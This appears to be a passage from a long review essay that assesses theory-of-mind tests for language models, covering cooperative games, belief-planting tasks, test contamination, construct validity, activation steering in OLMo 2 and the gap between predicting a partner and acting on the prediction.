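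Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what their partners know but can't use it. The standard set doesn't support this for the two Gemini models, which completed more tasks than they correctly answered questions about. The gap on the hard set may come partly from how the set was made. Its examples were mostly tasks that models had failed to complete, which lowers completion rates but gives no similar reason for question scores to fall. All seven models did better on the questions in the hard set than in the standard one. SimpleToM found a gap between knowing and predicting without selecting items this way, so the conclusion may still be right.

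Even with the formal notation, only the positions and states of objects count towards success, so agents could complete a three-level task without anyone knowing what anyone else knows. The locked rooms and private facts make the tasks social. The evidence for this is fairly good, since in a manual review, 37 of 40 failures were attributed to problems such as withheld information and messages to the wrong partner. However, the published comparison has no human scores, so it is unclear how often three people with so few messages would succeed.

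### Choosing the same word

Two months later, a team at Google published a much simpler game based on Schelling points, which are choices that people settle on without communicating because they stand out to everyone involved. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) gives two copies of a model different professions and the same four words, and the copies win if they choose the same word.

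In one game, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other, and both always know which case applies.

| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | stitches | It suits both professions |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon has only their own profession to go by, and the tailor knows this |
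| Neither player | bicycle | It favours neither profession |

A tailor who thinks only about tailoring will always choose "fabric". To win when only the tailor is informed, the tailor has to avoid both "fabric" and "stitches", because the surgeon has no reason to prefer "stitches".

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten such scenarios, with three prompts for each situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game when at least one player was informed. The other models were generally much weaker, and most succeeded in only 20% to 30% of games when just one player was informed. When neither player was informed, most of these models succeeded in 10% to 30% of games if the prompt told them to consider the other player's knowledge. Without that instruction, they almost never succeeded, and even Gemini struggled. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected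 word one time in 16, or about 6%.

These results are preliminary, as Rocca and colleagues acknowledge. With only ten scenarios, a score of 20% for one prompt means two games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so its associations helped decide which words were "expected", which may have raised its score. It was the only leading model in the study, so the claim that only frontier models succeed rests on a single case. No people have played the game for comparison yet, so we don't know whether a real tailor and surgeon would settle on "bicycle".

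### Making someone believe something

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) reverses the ExploreToM task. The model has to give a character a particular belief by moving people and objects, rather than read a story and say what the character believes.

One goal requires Olivia to be in the cafeteria and the laptop to be in reception, while she believes it is in the break room. The model can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Olivia has to leave before the laptop is moved, or she will see it happen. Harder goals combine up to three beliefs or involve what one person thinks another believes.

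The researchers set six models 600 tasks, of which 440 involved a false belief. They also turned each task into a story with questions, and a model passed only if it got every question right. Forty people did 15 of the acting tasks each. These are the percentages passed on the false-belief tasks:

| | By acting | By answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| People | 54.8 | – |
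| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0 | 7.3 |

GPT-5 had the lowest question score of the four newer models but was far ahead when it had to act. Exposure to published ExploreToM items is a poor explanation for this lead, because those items are questions. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have made them better at tasks that require action.

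The human score is harder to interpret. The participants dragged pictures around a screen, while the models worked in text. People did unexpectedly badly in a text-only pilot. The participants were also ordinary users of a paid survey site, except that they had passed two practice tasks on false beliefs. GPT-5 did better than them on this task, but we don't know how much of the difference comes from theory of mind and how much from patience with a fiddly puzzle.

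Slater and colleagues used the same goals in five settings. The models as a group did somewhat better in a hotel and worse at a wedding reception than in a government building, although the required reasoning was the same. People's scores varied less across settings.

### Practice or ability?

All three of these tests can use new items each time, but a developer who knows the rules can generate thousands of practice games. Rocca and colleagues recommend training models on cooperative games because they doubt that more false-belief stories would help. This may produce better models, but it would also turn games like theirs into training material.

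A model could learn something quite shallow from such practice. In the word game, three rules would be enough: choose the shared word if both players are informed, the uninformed player's word if only one is informed, and the odd word out if neither is. Many of Slater and colleagues' simpler goals can be achieved with a routine of showing someone the object, sending them away and moving it. In EnactToM, an agent that always sent its private facts on the first turn would have saved the picture frame without considering what anybody knew.

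To test whether a model is reasoning or applying a learned rule, researchers can change a game so that the two lead to different answers. Suppose the surgeon has been wrongly told that the other player is a gardener, and the tailor knows this. The words are "scalpel", "fabric", "stitches" and "gloves". The surgeon will probably choose "gloves", which suits both a surgeon and a gardener, so the tailor should too. A model that had only learned to pick the word that suits both players' real professions would choose "stitches". Rocca and colleagues' current game contains no false beliefs, so this situation would be new.

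EnactToM would need a different change, such as a scenario in which B already knows about cabinet 43 but lacks some other fact, and A can send only one message. Announcing the cabinet would then waste that message. In Slater and colleagues' task, people always go where the model sends them and form beliefs only from what they see. The usual strategy would fail if two rooms had a window between them, or if a colleague phoned Olivia with the news.

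Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing such changes before scoring the model, then reporting its scores on both versions with margins of error. A gap larger than chance would be evidence that the model had practised the original, but not proof, because the altered version might be harder. People should therefore play both versions too. The absence of a gap is informative only while the change is new, because once researchers publish the altered version, developers can generate practice games for it as well.

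Researchers could hold back a rule instead of just the items. A few EnactToM tasks contain devices that work unexpectedly, such as a switch that operates something in another room. The next version could include a device that nobody has described. This would bring back the main drawback of private tests, since outsiders couldn't check the rule until after its first use. But a developer could no longer build practice material just by reading the paper.

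Training a model on one game and testing it on the others would be even more informative, but none of the three studies tried this. If practice at choosing words made agents better at deciding whom to tell about a cabinet, a strategy specific to the word game would be unlikely to explain the improvement.

### Models kept unchanged

To prevent companies from training away a model's failures, Hu and colleagues recommend testing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. A company can change a closed model's parameters or, as they point out, simply add examples to its prompt, but it can't do either to a copy of a model saved on someone else's computer. If a saved model passes a test that it failed last year, the cause must be a change in the items, the prompt or the scoring.

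Running the model on a researcher's own computer also keeps test items private, because no company receives them. If the model runs on a company's servers instead, the company can still receive items that were never published.

Freezing a downloaded copy of a model does not undo its earlier training. DeepSeek R1, for example, had probably seen some of ToMi, and a saved copy will still contain whatever it learned from those stories. Freezing one model also does not protect the next, which its developer may train on everything published in the meantime. Jacovi and colleagues would also treat a model as contaminated if it was trained on the output of a contaminated model.

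The proposal also leaves out many of the most capable models. Twelve of the 14 models that played the word game were open-weight, and none of those twelve matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. But researchers can save copies of open-weight models, which they can't do with Gemini. A copy of Google's Gemma 4 saved in July 2026 can't have trained on later discussions of the game, so researchers can test both that copy and its successors on every new version of the game.

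## What a test score can show about theory of mind in a model

If a saved copy of a model answered every item on a new false-belief test correctly, and researchers proved that its training data contained nothing like the test, contamination couldn't explain the score. People would still disagree about whether the model has a theory of mind, because they mean different things by the phrase.

### Matching answers and matching computations

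Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute to this ambiguity. They treat theory of mind as an inference from what someone does, A, to the mental state behind it, M. When Sally walks to the basket, an onlooker infers that she thinks the marble is there. In symbols, M = f(A), where f is the onlooker's computation. A model with the same information reaches its own answer, M′, by a computation f′.

Saying that a model has a theory of mind can mean that it gives the answers people give, or that it reaches them the way people do. Hu and colleagues observe that most of the evidence for theory of mind in models compares answers, while critics such as Ullman alter the stories to show that models must compute their answers differently from people. Both sides can be right, because a model could match people's answers on the original stories but reach them in another way.

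Psychologists disagree about how people infer mental states from behaviour. On the classic account, people have something like a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and they use it to work back from an action to the belief behind it. Some psychologists think people instead imagine themselves in the other person's position, and others think they link visible behaviour directly to mental states. So nobody can yet specify exactly what a model's computation would have to match.

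Hu and colleagues imagine a machine that multiplies by looking up products in a table. It can match people's answers without matching their usual method. They add that people sometimes use tables too. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 without working it out, and a psychologist probably answers the Sally-Anne question in much the same way, though the psychologist can also handle cases they haven't memorized.

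Hu and colleagues also give the example of a robot that passes the mirror test. In this test, an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. If it touches its own forehead instead of the reflection, it is counted as recognising itself. An engineer who has heard of the test could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. Hu and colleagues argue that this would not prove either that the robot recognises itself or that the test never measured self-recognition in people, because the robot can pass without using the method that people use.

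### Kosinski's argument from behaviour

The engineer's choice resembles one that Hu and colleagues find in Kosinski's paper: either theory of mind has emerged in language models, or the classic tasks never measured it in people. Kosinski is more cautious and leaves the verdict to the reader, but the argument is serious. Psychologists credit a child with understanding beliefs because of the child's answers, without inspecting the computations behind them. If a model passes the same kind of task with stricter controls, anyone who refuses it the same credit needs a reason.

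A common reason for denying that a model has theory of mind is that a computer only follows instructions. The philosopher John Searle argued this with his Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Kosinski agrees that nothing in that room understands Chinese. He imagines a perfect copy of a Chinese speaker's brain in which every neuron is a tiny room like Searle's. None of the people in these rooms understands Chinese, yet he thinks we should credit the whole brain with understanding it, and with theory of mind. If he is right, a network can have abilities that none of its parts has.

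This answers the claim that calculation can never amount to theory of mind, but not the objection from Hu and colleagues, which is only that different calculations can produce the same answers. The either/or also leaves out the possibility that a test measures one thing in one group and something else in another. A spelling test measures spelling in pupils who work from memory, but it measures dictionary use in a pupil who has a dictionary under the desk. That pupil's full marks are no reason to doubt the test for the other pupils.

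The robot is an unfair comparison for a capable model, though. Its single rule would fail if the dot were on its arm, while GPT-4 had to track what a character had seen, read or heard to pass Kosinski's controls. The more situations a rule covers, the harder it is to distinguish from theory of mind. Kosinski also argues, following Alan Turing, that the difference matters little in practice. A machine that tracks people's beliefs accurately can advise or deceive them whether it has theory of mind or only follows rules.

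### Why a test that works for children may not work for a model

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists have some evidence that false-belief tests have construct validity for people. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, note that people who retake the tests tend to get similar results, and that scores correlate with social abilities outside the test, such as detecting lies. Researchers would have to establish this separately for models. Unlike a three-year-old, a model that has read descriptions of the test can recognise the type of story and give the answer that usually follows.

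A model can also answer from general knowledge. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because that is where people keep forks.

Across the 11 models Kosinski tested, scores on the contents tasks and the transfer tasks had a correlation of 0.98, and he infers that a single ability may drive both. But most of the models solved few or no tasks of either kind, and the newest one did best on both. Almost any two tests that newer models do better on would correlate strongly in such a group. The evidence for a single ability would be more convincing if, among models of similar general ability, those with higher false-belief scores were also better at detecting lies.

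A test score can overstate or understate a model's theory of mind, as happened with a test of social blunders. In each story, someone says something hurtful without knowing a relevant fact. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* reports that Meta's LLaMA2 outperformed the human participants on this test and GPT-4 did badly. When Strachan and colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, LLaMA2's advantage proved illusory, possibly because it tended to assume the speaker didn't know, whatever the story. GPT-4 could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to an answer.

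### Learning about beliefs from text

Some researchers think that people also learn to reason about beliefs partly from language. If they do, learning from text does not disqualify a model from having theory of mind. Kosinski cites evidence that people with very little exposure to language acquire theory of mind late, and that children who take part in more family discussions tend to be better at it. He therefore regards a model's exposure to stories about mistaken people as inevitable and central to his argument. A reader has to understand that beliefs differ between people and can be wrong to make sense of "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", and a model might have to learn the same thing to predict such sentences.

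A model seems able to learn about beliefs from text, but it can also learn how false-belief tests go. A good score on such a test doesn't show whether the model has learned about beliefs or only about the tests.

Pang, Pang and colleagues make a similar point in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025), a reply to Kosinski. People with a theory of mind wrote the training text and gave the feedback used in post-training, so a model might pass a test by reproducing patterns in what they wrote. Pang and colleagues ask for tasks with radically different patterns, not just new names and objects, and for the kind of cumulative evidence that researchers on animal minds have spent decades collecting.

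They also think developers have probably trained or engineered models explicitly to pass, because scores jumped so suddenly, but this is a guess. They suggest looking for a sign of such training, which is that a model attributes false beliefs where none exist, for instance when a container is transparent. Two 2026 studies of open-weight models give a reason to doubt that sign.

### Twelve stories in 192 versions

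Both studies use stories that the cognitive scientist Sean Trott and others wrote for an earlier paper. In each story, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. Each of the 12 stories has 16 versions. In half of them, the first character is away during the move and so has a false belief about where the object is. In the other half, the first character watches the move and has a true belief. Half of the versions end with a belief, as in "John thinks the book is in the", and half with an action, as in "John goes to get the book from the". The versions also vary which place the story mentions first and last. A model that always chose the original place, or always the place mentioned last, would score 50%.

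The researchers read off the probability that a model gave to each place as the next word. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, convert the two probabilities into log odds,

log [p(original place) / p(new place)],

which should be positive when the owner missed the move and negative when the owner saw it. If a model gives "box" 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, and the book was first in the box, the log odds are log 3 = 1.10.

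Trott and colleagues tested 41 models from five families. In 14 of them, the answers depended reliably on whether an object's owner had seen it being moved. The models scored 56.4% on average and the best scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 8 points. They left out the leading closed models, so these scores don't show what the best current systems can do.

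The word "thinks" made both people and models more likely to choose the original place. One explanation is that a speaker who was sure would tend to say "John knows", so "John thinks the book is in the box" suggests that it may not be there. The effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for models. Whether the owner had seen the move affected people much more than it affected any model. Trott and colleagues conclude that patterns in language could account for the human response to "thinks" but, on this evidence, not for the full human response to what the owner saw. The remaining gap is more striking because the models had read far more text than any person does.

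They also checked whether the same passages were hard for models and people, which comes closer to comparing their computations than a total score does. The best model accounted for 26% of the variation in human answers across passages. That figure probably understates the resemblance. Each of the 613 participants answered one passage, so there were only about three human answers per passage, and even a perfect copy of human reasoning would not predict such noisy data well.

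### What the average conceals

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same 192 passages to 17 models. They searched the training data of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 and did not find the stories. For these models, the test is therefore close to the imagined one that nobody had leaked, although the stories still follow the Sally-Anne plot. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pre-training. Each figure covers 48 passages, and the last column averages the other four.

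| Parameters | False belief, action | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, action | True belief, "thinks" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.0 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 51.6 |
| 7 billion | 4.2 | 56.2 | 100.0 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| 13 billion | 54.2 | 93.8 | 89.6 | 18.8 | 64.1 |
| 32 billion | 83.3 | 97.9 | 75.0 | 35.4 | 72.9 |

The averages suggest steady progress with size, but the separate columns don't. On a test made up only of false-belief stories ending in "thinks", the 13-billion model would score 93.8% and look better than most adults. Yet when John watched the move, it still chose the original place 81.2% of the time (100 − 18.8). What John saw therefore changed its answers by only

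93.8 − 81.2 = 12.6 points.

The same subtraction for the 32-billion-parameter model gives 33.3 points when the question uses "thinks" and 58.3 points when it asks about an action. The model was clearly using information about what John saw, and it used that information more when the question did not mention thinking. A single benchmark score would not show that the model used this information or that its use depended on the wording.

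Adults show a weaker form of the same imbalance, finding the true-belief versions slightly harder than the false-belief ones, although young children find false beliefs harder. Across the 17 models, training to follow instructions reduced the influence of the wording, while training for reasoning increased it. The increase fits the earlier result in which o1-preview got every false-belief question right but only 36% of the true-belief ones.

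OLMo 2 over-attributed false beliefs before any post-training, so that error is a poor sign that a developer deliberately trained a model on theory-of-mind tests. The tendency may come from retellings of Sally-Anne on the web, from how people ordinarily use the word "think", or from both. To find out, Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest pre-training a model on text without the classic stories. Hu and colleagues mention a similar experiment that would train one model on text with words such as "know" and "believe" and another on text without them.

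### Evidence from inside the model

Open-weight models also let researchers examine the numbers a model computes between reading a story and answering. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jamali and others, who found information about true and false beliefs in models' embeddings. This finding shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A story in which John leaves before the object is moved also differs in wording from one in which he stays, so what looks like a representation of belief could be a representation of the word "leaves".

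A stronger test is to change a model's internal activations and see how its answers change. Kouwenhoven and colleagues did this with the instruction-tuned, 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They ran pairs of passages that were identical except that one ended with "thinks" and the other with an action, then subtracted the activations for one from those for the other. The difference, which they call a *think* vector, captures how the model responds to the change in wording. They then added or subtracted this vector while the model read other passages. To keep a story's details from leaking into its own result, they built the vector for each story from the other 11.

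Adding an internal signal associated with the word "thinks" to false-belief passages that ended with an action raised the model's accuracy, just as putting the word in the text would have done. Adding the signal to the matching true-belief passages lowered accuracy, and subtracting it from true-belief passages with "thinks" raised accuracy. The signal can therefore change the model's answers regardless of what each character saw.

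The vector concerns how a question is worded, not any particular belief. It comes from only two kinds of ending, which also differ in grammar. Kouwenhoven and colleagues want to repeat the work with verbs such as "believe" and "assume". They also cite a 2025 study by Wu and others that isolated small parts of a model that seem to specialise in false-belief stories.

Hu and colleagues warn that researchers who look inside a model must still decide what would count as representing a belief. They suggest starting from psychologists' accounts of the variables involved. For Sally and Anne, researchers could look for a representation of where Sally thinks the marble is, separate from where it really is. Switching only Sally's belief from the basket to the box should make the model predict that she will look in the box, tell a friend that the marble is there and show no surprise at finding it. The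 model's answer about the marble's real location shouldn't change. Changing a single entry in a table of remembered answers would not have all of those effects.

### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

In the tests above, a model predicts what a character will do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this literal theory of mind and distinguish it from functional theory of mind, adapting one's own behaviour to another agent. People who can predict a partner's behaviour normally use the prediction, so psychologists rarely need to test the two separately. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume this of language models, and that most benchmarks are broken because they measure only prediction.

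Their experiment uses rock, paper, scissors. The partner makes the same move in all 100 rounds, for example always rock, so a player who notices should keep playing paper. They had each model choose its moves and, with a separate prompt, predict the partner's next move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measure play by regret per round,

(1/T) Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where T is the number of rounds, r*ₜ is what the best possible player earns in round t, and rₜ is what the model earns. The best player earns 1 every time. Someone who chooses at random averages 0 and so has a regret of 1. The third column of the table gives the regret that each player would have had by acting on its own predictions.

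| Player | Correct predictions (%) | Regret if it had acted on them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4 | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7 | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1 | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8 | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2 | 0.056 | 0.973 |

Llama 2 70B predicted nearly every move the other player made but still played about as well as a random player. Evidently, a model can correctly predict what someone will do without acting on that prediction.

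The experiment is less informative about theory of mind. A model can predict a partner who always plays rock by counting moves, without any idea of what the partner believes. The simple learning program only tallies past moves and their results, yet it scores best on both measures. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define the ability by the problem it solves and don't require an explicit model of a mind. Under the view that Hu and colleagues prefer, the program counts as another lookup table.

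The models are also old, and Riemer and colleagues report that Llama 3 did better. But SimpleToM and EnactToM found versions of the gap in newer models, and the October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still lists the "knowing-doing gap" among the criticisms of these tests. GPT-5 is a partial exception, since in Slater and colleagues' task it did slightly better at planting beliefs than at answering questions about them.

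### What a high score supports

A high score on a published test shows that the model can answer those items. If its training data is secret, the score doesn't establish how well the model would do on new items of the same kind, let alone in a conversation.

A high score on a fresh test of the same form supports a somewhat larger claim, that the model has a method for stories of this kind and isn't reciting answers. The method may still be shallow and work only on such stories. The OLMo 2 results also show that new items alone are not enough to establish that the method depends on what the character knows. To claim that, researchers also need to include true beliefs, vary the wording of the question and report each combination separately.

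Several different tests can support a claim about a general ability, because a single shortcut is unlikely to work on all of them. In an early comparison, reprinted in van Dijk's *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (2025), 11 models from 2023 and earlier were given Sally-Anne stories, stories about lies, jokes and sarcasm, and a test of nested intentions, some of which children aged 7 to 10 also took. Completely rewriting the stories about lies and sarcasm hardly affected the larger models. But rewriting the Sally-Anne story about one character's belief about another's belief lowered even GPT-4's score to well below the children's, so either set alone would have given a misleading picture of GPT-4.

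At least one of the tests should require the model to act on what others believe. All of them should be new to it, because a developer can train a model on five kinds of test just as they can on one. A model that did as well as people under those conditions would have theory of mind in the sense of matching human behaviour. To claim that it also works the way people do, researchers would need to find that it makes similar mistakes, and that changing its internal representation of a belief changes every answer that depends on that belief.
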